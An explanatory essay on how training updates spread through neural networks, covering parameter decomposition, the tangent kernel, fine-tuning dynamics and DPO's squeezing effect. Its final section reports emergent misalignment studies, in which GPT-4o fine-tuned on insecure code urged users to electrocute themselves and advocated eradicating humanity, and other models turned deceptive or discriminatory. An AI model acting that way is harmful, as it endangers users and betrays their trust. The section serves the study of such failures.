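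The method required too much compute for anything much larger, because each component is as big as the whole network. It also requires a good guess at how many components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each a single outer product. Each piece has the same form as a stored pair, with a key part that determines what it responds to and a value part that determines what it adds to the output.

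They also replaced the estimates from gradients with a direct test of whether removing a piece changes the network's output. A small auxiliary network predicts the importance $g$ of each piece for the current input, from 0 to 1. Each piece is then multiplied by a random number between its $g$ and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere between off and on. The output has to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps the importances as low as possible.

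Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried a version of this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using one sentence saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and another saying that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active pieces. One in the first layer was active only at "Woods", and suppressing its direction made "golf" much less probable with little effect on other facts. For basketball they had to suppress two pieces, one for the first name and one for the surname. The edited model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with Tiger Woods, so the piece served the association from Woods to golf but not the reverse. A decomposition fitted to two sentences can't show what else the pieces do in ordinary text, although a check on 100 other made-up examples suggested that the edits were narrow.

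### A whole language model in rank-one pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer transformer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the embedding table, which holds more than half of the parameters, and decomposed the 24 matrices in the layers, which hold about 28 million. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the company where much of the team works, illustrates the aim with a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, which it should be possible to remove from the weights without hurting predictions for texts that don't require it.

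Their method is stricter about unimportant pieces than its predecessor. Random choices seldom find the worst combination of pieces to weaken or remove, so at every training step an optimiser searches for combinations that damage the output as much as possible. Training then adjusts the pieces to reduce that damage. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition because of this search.

The strictness is needed because a decomposition can itself be a lookup table, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe how to build one from any network. For each training text, they invent a piece that alone reproduces the network's output on that text, and mark it as important only for that text. They then add a last piece that makes the total equal the real weights, and mark it as never important. This decomposition matches every output using one piece per text, but it reveals nothing about how the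 network works, because the pieces were invented without looking inside it. The trick fails when the pieces marked unimportant can be on or off in any combination, because they then change the output.

They also checked for a milder form of the same problem, in which the method creates narrow pieces for particular texts. If it were doing this, it would create more of them when more pieces were available. They varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which imitate a layer's output with a much wider replacement layer, used nearly all the pieces available to them.

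In the main decomposition, 38,912 pieces were available and 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1 percent) were important at any one token, including 19 in the second layer and 92 in the last. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so 205 pieces amount to between 1 and 3 percent of the network's 28 million weights. Together, the 9,972 pieces contain about as many numbers as the original weights. The decomposition therefore shortens the description of the network at a single token, but not of the network as a whole.

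The table shows how well the pieces replace the original network. The loss uses natural logarithms. The last column gives the share of training after which the original network reached the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
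| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With about 205 pieces per token (the fourth row), the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens instead of 15. That is a modest loss for switching off 98 percent of the pieces, but nearly nine tenths of the training went into improvements of this size. The short descriptions must therefore leave out a good part of what the network learned late in training.

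A single piece can also span several attention heads. Each attention block in this model has six heads working in parallel, and each head has its own section of the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly a position draws on each earlier position. None of the query and key pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues examined in the second layer lay within a single head, although researchers have often treated the head as the natural unit of study. One query piece and one key piece together direct attention to the tokens just before the current one, and they do so in several heads. Removing that query piece greatly reduced average attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece changed it very little.

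Those two pieces are important at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of all tokens, so not every piece is specialised. Others in the same layer respond mainly to the word "it", or to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but". A method that separates pieces by when they are important has little information for separating pieces that are always important. Under the LessWrong linkpost for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter asked about this and was told that the method would have trouble with many circuits in one layer that are all in use at every token.

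### Does every weight do everything?

People sometimes say that every weight in a network does everything, which is nearly right for individual weights but not for the rank-one pieces that add up to a weight matrix. Each piece normally has a nonzero entry at every place in its matrix. A weight in the second layer's query matrix is therefore a sum of contributions from about fifteen pieces with different roles, and has no role of its own. The pieces share all their weights, like the rotated keys for France and Germany, but most of them make little difference to the output at most tokens.

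If the pieces work separately, we should be able to change one without affecting the rest of the network's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons. They chose a piece in the third layer that is active at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but not at colons elsewhere. They kept its key part and replaced its value part with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

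Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model's matrices. In text around emoticons, additions trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit, but in text at large they had more. Additions trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects in both. The researchers chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to deal with nothing else, so they call the example cherry-picked.

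*Exploration: Fine-Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a follow-up at Goodfire on the same model, describes two attempts to remove a much broader ability, predicting German. The first rescaled 16 pieces that mattered for German. It often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too, because most of the 16 dealt with foreign languages in general. The second rescaled a single piece whose label mentioned only German. Training this one number on about four German tokens reduced German predictions to chance level with little damage to English, while the LoRA additions needed 32 tokens. French and Spanish remained almost intact, but Italian suffered, apparently because the piece was not purely German. The comparison with LoRA somewhat favours the single piece, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text. The pattern of damage suggests that this model uses some parts of its weights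 for foreign text in general and others for particular languages, without a clean separation between them.

How separate the pieces look also depends on how strict the test is. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that correctly predict a closing bracket after "< u , v" when all other pieces are off. The same 14 fail completely when an adversary chooses which of the other pieces to leave on. For the shorter text "< u", a set that withstands such an adversary has 162 pieces.

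The whole decomposition fails if an adversary searches long enough for the worst combination of unimportant pieces. The damage is measured as the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero if the two agree. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320, by which point the predictions had nothing to do with the original ones. The researchers would like more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit the slight interference between pieces that are otherwise idle.

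The associative memory shows how powerful that exploit is. With 10,000 random pairs in 1,000 dimensions, crosstalk gave a typical wrong candidate a score of 0.1, because positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. An adversary who removes all the negative contributions for one wrong candidate raises its score to about 3.2, far above the right candidate's 1. We should therefore expect some of the collapse in any network that stores a great deal in overlapping directions, and it doesn't prove that the pieces are wrong. But it does mean that the "unimportant" pieces are unimportant in ordinary combinations, not in all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness is enough for explanations of single predictions to add up to an explanation of the network.

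It is also unclear whether the result carries over to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the adversarial method to one matrix from each of three models. To check whether the pieces had a recognisable theme, they gave a language model four text examples on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. The language model scored 0.37 on pieces from GPT-2 small, but only 0.20 on those from Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on those from Qwen-3-8B, which have roughly 2 and 8 billion parameters. Removing selected pieces from the two larger models was no more precise than removing random ones.

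Cao and colleagues tested a competitor to their own method on one matrix at a time, so the competitor might do better with different settings or when decomposing the full model. Their own method scored 0.62 and 0.57 on the same two matrices, which is some evidence that weights in larger models also divide into parts with distinct roles. However, it requires only that the active pieces reproduce the matrix's output on real text, not that the inactive ones be harmless in every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced that stricter condition to prevent a lookup table from counting as an explanation.

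## Why a step on one input changes the output on others

In an associative memory, correcting the output for one input changes the output for another in proportion to the dot product of their keys. A similar rule holds for small steps in a deep network, even though it has many matrices with nonlinear functions between them. The rule replaces each input's key with a list of how sensitive the network's output for that input is to each weight.

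Take a network with a single output number $f(x)$. The gradient of this output, $\nabla f(x)$, gives its sensitivity to each weight, as the gradient of the loss does for the loss. Suppose the network takes a training step on $x$. The loss $L$ depends on the weights only through $f(x)$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla L=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\,\nabla f(x)$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial f(x)$ is the error signal. For the loss $\frac12(f(x)-y)^2$ it is $f(x)-y$, the amount by which the output exceeds the target $y$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the weights by

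$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\,\nabla f(x)$$

Now consider another input, $x'$. If the weights move only slightly, the change in its output is about equal to each weight's movement times the sensitivity of $f(x')$ to that weight, added up over all weights. That sum is $\nabla f(x')\cdot\Delta\theta$. Inserting the step gives

$$\Delta f(x')\approx-\eta\,K(x',x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)},\qquad K(x',x)=\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

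$K$ is the tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). A weight contributes to it only if both $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are sensitive to that weight. The step moves each weight in proportion to how sensitive $f(x)$ is to it, and this movement changes $f(x')$ in proportion to how sensitive $f(x')$ is to the same weight.

The two outputs move in the same direction if $K(x',x)$ is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative. If it is zero, the step leaves $f(x')$ unchanged, to this approximation. In a lookup table, $K$ is zero for any two different inputs, because each output depends on a single weight of its own. But $K$ can also be zero for inputs that share all their weights, as with the rotated keys for France and Germany, where the contributions of different weights cancel. For $x'=x$, $K$ is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so a small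 enough step never moves an input's own output the wrong way.

### Cat, dog and stone

A simple example is the network $f=w\cdot x$, with three weights that all start at zero. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the input, so its kernel is $K(x',x)=x'\cdot x$. The inputs are (1, 1, 0) for "cat", (1, 0.8, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1) for "stone", and the network takes one training step on "cat" with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.25. The error signal is −1, so the step adds 0.25 × (1, 1, 0) to the weights. The last two columns show the same step with one-hot inputs, in which each word has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere.

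| Input | $K$ with "cat" | Output after the step | $K$, one-hot inputs | Output, one-hot inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| dog | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| stone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one-hot inputs, the network is a lookup table, so the step changes only the output for "cat". For an input with a negative kernel value, such as (−1, 0, 1), the original step would lower the output to −0.25.

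If the target of 1 means "is an animal", the step on "cat" also improves the answer for "dog", but if it means "purrs", the same step makes the answer for "dog" worse. A correcting step on "dog", with a target of 0, lowers its output from 0.45 to about 0.27, but also lowers the output for "cat" from 0.5 to about 0.3. The weights (−4, 5, 0) would give exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", but alternating steps on the two words approach them slowly. After the first few rounds, halving the remaining error takes about 200 more rounds. With one-hot inputs, three steps on "cat" more than halve its error.

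### Hidden features and the kernel

In the one-layer network, the inputs fix the kernel once and for all. A network with a hidden layer can change it. Let the hidden units compute $h_j(x)=g(w_j\cdot x)$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, and let the output be $f(x)=\sum_j a_j h_j(x)$. The sensitivity of the output to $a_j$ is $h_j(x)$, and its sensitivity to the weights $w_j$ is $a_j\,g'(w_j\cdot x)\,x$. The kernel is therefore

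$$K(x',x)=\sum_j h_j(x')\,h_j(x)+(x'\cdot x)\sum_j a_j^2\,g'(w_j\cdot x')\,g'(w_j\cdot x)$$

The part from the output weights is the dot product of the two inputs' hidden features. The part from the input weights is the dot product of the inputs, multiplied by a measure of how much the two inputs use the same hidden units. With ReLU, $g'$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so only units active for both inputs contribute.

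For different one-hot inputs, $x'\cdot x$ is zero, so $K$ depends only on the hidden features. If the network also has no nonlinear function, the hidden features of a word are just its embedding row. Suppose there are two hidden units, the rows are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and both output weights are 1. Both outputs are then 1 and $K$ is zero, so a step on "cat" leaves the output for "dog" unchanged.

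If both words now have a target of 2, one step on the two together, again with a learning rate of 0.25, moves both rows in the direction of the output weights, to (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 1.25). This raises their dot product, and so $K$, from 0 to 0.625, which means a later correction for "cat" will also move the output for "dog". If the target for "dog" had been 0 instead, its row would have moved to (−0.25, 0.75), making $K$ −0.125. Words that need similar corrections become linked, so a later correction for one also changes the output for the other.

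Much of the mathematical theory leaves out changes in the kernel during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) recounts. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), the fixed kernel approximates the whole course of training well for sufficiently wide networks. This makes the problem tractable, but in such a network the kernel value for "cat" and "dog" would stay the same throughout training.

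### Local elasticity and stiffness

How far a step spreads can also be measured directly, by taking the step and comparing the outputs before and after. He and Su did this in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019). They called a network locally elastic if a step on one input hardly changes its predictions for dissimilar inputs. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) writes the measure as a ratio:

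$$\text{LE}(x,x')=\frac{\text{size of the change in the scores for }x'}{\text{size of the change in the scores for }x}$$

For a single output and a small step, this ratio is $|K(x',x)|/K(x,x)$. When the step is on "cat", it is 0.9 for "dog" and 0 for "stone". In VGG-19, a trained image classifier, the ratio depended on how similar the two images were in meaning.

Linear classifiers did not show local elasticity. The example of the cat, the dog and the stone is also linear, but its inputs were chosen so that similar things have similar numbers. Pixels don't have this property, because two bright photographs have a large dot product whatever they show. *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) reports, citing He and Su's experiments, that models trained with a fixed tangent kernel are more locally elastic than linear models but far less so than ordinary networks. This suggests that much of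 the selectivity comes from features learned in training.

In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) tracked the measure through training. Using a revised version on three standard image collections, they found that a step on one image mainly changed predictions for images of the same class. In networks that predict a number instead of a class, the original measure changed rapidly at first and then stayed large, so these networks did not end up treating each input separately.

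The ratio has no sign, so it can't show whether the spread was useful. Stiffness, which Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, proposed, records what a step on one example does to the loss on another. Multiplying the change in $f(x')$ by the error signal for $x'$ gives

$$\Delta L(x')\approx-\eta\,K(x',x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

If $K$ is positive, the step moves the output on $x'$ toward its target when both outputs are too low or both are too high, and away from it when one is too low and the other too high.

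Fort and colleagues measured stiffness in image classifiers and a text transformer. Stiffness depended on the classes of the two examples, the distance between them, the stage of training and the learning rate. A step on one example influenced neighbours within a critical distance, which changed during training. In CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are sorted into 20 broader groups, the pattern of stiffness between classes partly reflected those groups. Fort and colleagues take high stiffness as a sign that a network is learning features that generalise.

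### From one output to a whole vocabulary

A language model has many outputs instead of one: the token scores, which a formula called softmax turns into probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adapted the kernel formula to this case. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), sets out the method in full. If $\pi(x')$ is the list of probabilities for the next token in context $x'$, a step on context $x$ with correct token $y$ changes their logarithms by

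$$\Delta\log\pi(x')=-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)+O(\eta^2)$$

$G$ is the error term, the model's probabilities in context $x$ minus a list with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. If the correct token is "bedroom" and has probability 1/64, its entry is −63/64, and every other token's entry is its own probability. $K$ is now a square table of numbers, because a correction to one token's score in context $x$ can change any token's score in context $x'$. $A$ subtracts the average score change, weighted by the probabilities in context $x'$, from each token's score change, because raising every score equally doesn't change the probabilities. $O(\eta^2)$ is the approximation error, which shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

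$K$ is simple when the update changes only the output table. Each token's score is the dot product of its row in the table with the model's final list of numbers, $h(x)$. A correction to one token's score carries over to the same token in the other context, $x'$, with a factor of $h(x')\cdot h(x)$. This dot product is the overlap of keys in an associative memory.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has only three words and we train the model to predict "bedroom" after "The cat is walking in the". The table shows how this changes the output for the context "A dog was running in a" when $\eta\,h(x')\cdot h(x)=0.5$.

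| Next word | Probability, cat context | Error term | Score change, dog context | Probability, dog context, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom | 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.45 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| kitchen | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| garden | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The weighted average of the score changes is −0.105, so the formula predicts that the log probability of "bedroom" rises by 0.555. The exact rise is 0.509, which differs from the prediction because the step is large.

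Fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model on a smaller collection of texts, usually trains it on whole answers. The model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens instead of its own guesses, so the effect of training on an answer is the sum of the effects of training on its tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of the answer for simplicity.

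### A four, a nine and a wrong label

Ren illustrates the decomposition with a classifier for handwritten digits. After one step on an image of a 4, with a high learning rate to make the effect visible, the network gave "4" a higher probability for that image. It also gave "4" a higher probability for an image of a 9, which looks similar, and this made its prediction for that image worse. The prediction for an image of a 0, which looks less like a 4, hardly changed.

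A longer experiment in the thesis suggests when this kind of spread helps. Ren trained a small network on artificial data with three overlapping classes, in which some examples had misleading labels. The network's prediction for such an example first moved towards the right answer and only later towards its label. Early on, the error terms of all the examples were similar in size, so the correctly labelled neighbours outweighed the one wrong label. As the network learned the neighbours, their error terms shrank, and the same kernel that had supported generalisation then allowed the network to memorise the wrong label.

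Ren then used these intermediate predictions as training labels for a second network. The second network was tested on a collection of small photographs in which a fifth of the labels had been randomly changed. It classified 40.8 percent of new images correctly, compared with 30.5 percent for a network trained on the labels as given. Stopping the first network early and using its final predictions gave 36.6 percent.

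### Answers that leak between questions

To study fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland trained several small language models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. For 500 of the questions, they tracked the log probability of the trained answer and of various alternatives.

The trained answer became steadily more probable. The probability of rephrased versions rose at first and later fell, while that of ungrammatical word sequences fell from the start. Ren explains this by two opposing effects. Training on an answer raises the probability of similar answers through the kernel, but the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so raising some lowers others. The first effect weakens as the model learns the answer, because the error term shrinks, and eventually the second outweighs it.

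One kind of alternative did not follow this pattern. When the researchers paired a question with the preferred answer to a different training question, the probability of this mismatched answer rose throughout training, though more slowly than that of the right answer. The probability of preferred answers from the test set, which the models had not trained on, rose and then fell. This difference makes it unlikely that the models had only learned the general style of preferred answers. Ren's explanation is that a mismatched answer becomes more probable both when the model trains on the question's own answer and when it trains on the mismatched answer with the question it belongs to. The second effect should be stronger if the two questions are similar.

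Ren and Sutherland propose that this leak may cause some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Ren describes a model that writes code using `fscore`, a function that does not exist in the library the code names, perhaps because forum posts use that name for the F1-score. The evidence for the leak is fairly direct, but the link to hallucination is still a hypothesis, because the experiment tracked the probability of ready-made answers, and a mismatched answer can become many times more probable without a model producing it.

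### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Developers also train models on answers the models should avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, uses pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The rejected answer's contribution to the step has the opposite sign, so it pushes that answer's probability down.

Suppose a model chooses among four tokens, A to D, with the probabilities in the second column below. We change only the output table and set the learning rate times the kernel to 1. Pushing down D lowers its score by 0.99, which is one minus its probability, and raises every other token's score by that token's probability. A has a probability of 0.80, so its score rises by far the most.

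| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.8 percentage points but raises A's by 9. Almost all of that gain comes from B and C, although neither was pushed down. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a simplified model like this one, pushing down a token always raises the most probable of the others, and they found that the effect is stronger when the rejected token is already unlikely. Pushing down the likely answer A instead spreads its lost probability over the other three.

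DPO pushes one answer up and another down. In the same context, two equal and opposite steps change only the scores of the preferred and rejected tokens, because the probabilities in the two error terms are the same and cancel. Ren accepts this but points out that the two answers usually diverge after a few tokens. From then on the model predicts their tokens in different contexts, and the cancellation is incomplete. In a small test with 16 tokens and random sequences, steps that only raised probabilities made the predictions flatter, while a mixture of raising and lowering steps concentrated them on a few tokens.

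The fine-tuned language models behaved as this account predicts. After prolonged DPO, the preferred answers became less probable along with the rejected ones, and even random word sequences lost probability faster than in ordinary fine-tuning. The lost probability went to the models' own most likely outputs. The researchers built a sequence from the most probable token at each position, and its probability rose throughout DPO.

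They also tested a remedy. If pushing down unlikely answers causes the damage, making the rejected answers more likely first should help, so they included these answers in the ordinary fine-tuning before DPO. The resulting model was slightly worse than the standard one at first. After four rounds of DPO, however, ChatGPT preferred its answers to the standard model's in 69 percent of comparisons, and Claude did in 60 percent. After six rounds, the figures were 67 and 54 percent. This intervention is better evidence for the explanation than the probability curves alone, although training on extra text might also help for other reasons.

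*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) gives a similar explanation for models that process both images and text. It attributes the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. DPO automatically takes smaller steps on pairs that the model separates well, but the reduction is often too small to prevent the damage.

A similar problem arises when a wrong answer contains correct steps. Ren describes a model that has to count the odd primes below 30. One of its wrong answers lists all the primes correctly but then leaves 29 out of the odd ones, giving eight instead of nine. Reinforcement learning that lowers the probability of the whole answer also lowers the probability of the correct list of primes, which the right answers need. For most of the 40 mathematics questions in one test, a single training step raised the probability of the right answers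 more when it left out the wrong ones.

Ren and colleagues then used a simplified version of the kernel formula to find the tokens in wrong answers where a penalty would harm the right answers most, and exempted them from it. For one model, this raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 41.1 to 41.9, while ignoring wrong answers altogether lowered it to 39.8. The gain is weak evidence, because most of it comes from solving one more problem out of 30 on one of the tests. The formula did better at predicting harm. Before any training, it identified at least half of the ten questions whose right answers would be harmed most, compared with about a fifth for a random ranking.

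### Where the formula stops holding

The kernel formula is a first-order approximation because it treats each sensitivity as constant during the step, although the step changes them. In the two-unit network with embedding rows, a step on "cat" alone should raise its output by 0.75 at a learning rate of 0.25, but the actual rise is 0.8125. At a tenth of the learning rate, the predicted rise is 0.075 and the actual rise is 0.075625, so the error is a hundred times smaller. The approximation is accurate enough for single small steps. Over thousands of steps, the kernel has to be recalculated as the weights change, and Ren notes that the terms left out of the approximation can become important.

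The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while language models usually train with Adam or a related optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so weights with small gradients move much more than they otherwise would. The first step of training is an extreme case, because every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the learning rate. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0.01, 0) and "moss" is (0, 1, 0), with all weights at zero and a target of 1 for "cat". One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 moves the output for "cat" to 0.25 and the output for "moss" to 0.0025. Adam with the same learning rate moves both to about 0.25, so the spillover is almost complete even though the kernel between the two inputs is only 0.01.

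Adam also has momentum, which means that each step includes part of the previous ones. Even an entry in a real lookup table would therefore keep changing for a while after its own training step, during steps on other inputs. Adam's different step sizes can be accounted for by scaling each weight's contribution to $K$ in the same way, but the effect of momentum depends on which examples came before. Ren's analysis leaves out both the step-size scaling and momentum.

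The kernel also changes during training. In Ren's digit classifier, its overall size changed a great deal over 1,000 passes through the training data. But after roughly the first 30 passes, the ranking of digits by how much a step on a given digit affected them stayed fairly stable. His explanations of fine-tuning depend on this stability, which is plausible there because fine-tuning usually changes a model's features only a little. It is less certain for training from scratch, where the model has yet to learn most of its features. The explanations also mostly use only the overall size of $K$, although $K$ can redirect a correction from one token to another.

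Finally, $K$ can be large whether or not the spread is correct. It was large for "cat" and "dog" whether the target meant "is an animal" or "purrs", and the step on a 4 made the prediction for a 9 worse because the network processed the two similarly. The formula includes the error on the trained input but not the right answer for the other input. To find out whether a language model spreads a new fact to the right places, researchers have to insert the fact and test the model on questions whose answers should change and on questions whose answers should not.

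## What an update changes in a language model, and what it misses

### One row in one batch

The most direct way to measure the effect of a training text is to train the same model with and without it and compare the results. This takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers usually estimate the effect instead. Speck and Shepard (2026) made this comparison in *Learned, Then Lost*, using GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters that each took about ten hours to train.

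The experiment used 32 models in eight groups of four, each model trained from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The models in a group started from the same random weights and received the same texts in the same order, except for one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. In one model, this row contained a 194-token passage about Jimmie Nicol, whose name occurs four times in the training data. In another, the passage was about an invented person, Gizmo Harrington, and in a third it consisted of random characters. The fourth model, the twin, kept its ordinary row.

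Fifty steps later, the models trained on the Harrington passage predicted it better than the models trained on the Nicol passage did, by 0.039 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) On the Nicol passage, the models trained on it led by 0.044 nats per token, and both advantages appeared in all eight groups. An advantage of 0.039 nats makes each token only about 4 percent more probable, but over the 194 tokens of the Harrington passage, it makes the whole passage roughly 1,900 times more probable.

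By the end of training, the differences were 0.0095 and −0.0093 nats, and neither was distinguishable from chance. With eight groups, the comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.025 nats for the Harrington passage and 0.079 nats for the Nicol passage. If the early effect had persisted at full size, Speck and Shepard would probably have detected it for Harrington. They could easily have missed it for Nicol, because 0.079 nats is nearly twice the early effect.

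Meanwhile the weights moved further apart. The distance between a model trained on the Harrington row and its twin was 1.4 after fifty steps, 220 at step 5,049 and 237 at the end. Averaged over the three kinds of passage, the final distance was 44 percent of the distance between models with different random starting weights. Random characters moved the weights about as far as fluent prose did, so the content of the row made almost no difference. Once two models differ slightly, they compute different gradients from the same text at every later step, and these differences add up. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to what one model has learned and the other has not.

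The experiment covers one pair of fluent passages, one small model and one early moment in training, when the learning rate was at its highest. Nearly all of the training was still to come, so many later steps could overwrite the passage. Speck and Shepard also added the comparison of the passages after settling their main plan, so the result needs repeating.

### Twenty steps on one strange text

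When training repeats a text, its effects on other contexts become large enough to see in what a model writes. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to randomly scrambled words, and trained versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama on them one at a time. During ordinary fine-tuning or further training on Wikipedia, the text replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive minibatches. The researchers measured what had changed after each run.

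Each text leads up to one of twelve keywords, which are names of colours, places, jobs and foods. To measure spillover, Sun and colleagues used other contexts that call for a word of the same type. For a colour, one such context is the beginning of a sentence about the colour of sand. The priming score is the average factor by which training raised the keyword's probability in these contexts:

$$S_{\text{prime}}=\operatorname*{average}_{c'}\;\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid c')}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid c')}$$

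A score of 1 means no change on average. The same ratio, computed on the context in the training text, measures how well the model memorised that text.

In one of the texts, people most often associate joy with vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as a colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. It described polluted water as often muddy brown but sometimes vermilion. We would expect this from the tangent kernel, because a colour word comes next after both "joy is associated with the colour" and "the colour of sand is", and a model represents the two contexts in similar ways. The keyword's probability also rose in contexts that called for a country or a job, but much less.

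Sun and colleagues compared eight properties of the texts, all measured before training, as predictors of priming. The best predictor was the probability that the model already gave the keyword in its context. Training usually caused priming when this probability was below about $10^{-3}$, and very little when it was above. The pattern appeared in all three model families. It also appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 minibatches apart.

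Part of the pattern could come from how much training has to raise the keyword's score. At the first step, a keyword with probability $10^{-5}$ and one with probability 0.1 have similar error terms (−0.99999 and −0.9), so training raises their scores by similar amounts. But the less likely keyword needs many more updates. Suppose a test context receives 60 percent of every increase in the keyword's score. Raising the keyword's probability from $10^{-5}$ to one half in its own context multiplies its odds there by about $10^5$, and its odds in the test context by about $10^{5\times0.6}$, or 1,000. If the keyword starts at 0.1, the two factors are only 9 and 3.7.

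If this explanation is right, priming should grow along with memorisation during training. The two grew together over the first five steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues conclude that they don't yet know the mechanism.

They did find two ways to reduce priming. One is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For instance, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion can first call them bright red-orange and then give vermilion as the more accurate word. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in the other two families, while the models still learned the original texts. Because the rewriting changed the keyword's probability but kept the content, the result is good evidence that the probability itself affects priming.

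For the other remedy, the researchers trained the model on a text, then reversed only the largest 8 percent of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, priming fell by a median of 96 percent, while memorisation of the text and general prediction on Wikipedia hardly worsened. When they instead kept only the largest 15 percent of the changes, both memorisation and priming remained. Either the largest changes or the remaining ones were therefore enough to reproduce the text, but the largest ones caused most of the priming. The reason is also unknown.

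### Broad changes from narrow fine-tuning

A fine-tuning run takes many steps on different examples that have something in common, and its effects can reach well beyond the subject of those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

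Broad changes like this need not be harmful. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it generally behave as if it were living in that century.

Domingues and colleagues tried thirteen harmful datasets on eight open-weight models. For twelve of the datasets, they also fine-tuned models on harmless answers to the same prompts, to check whether the answers themselves caused the harm. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. The harmless answers produced almost no increase in bad behaviour, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the wording of the test questions can explain the effect.

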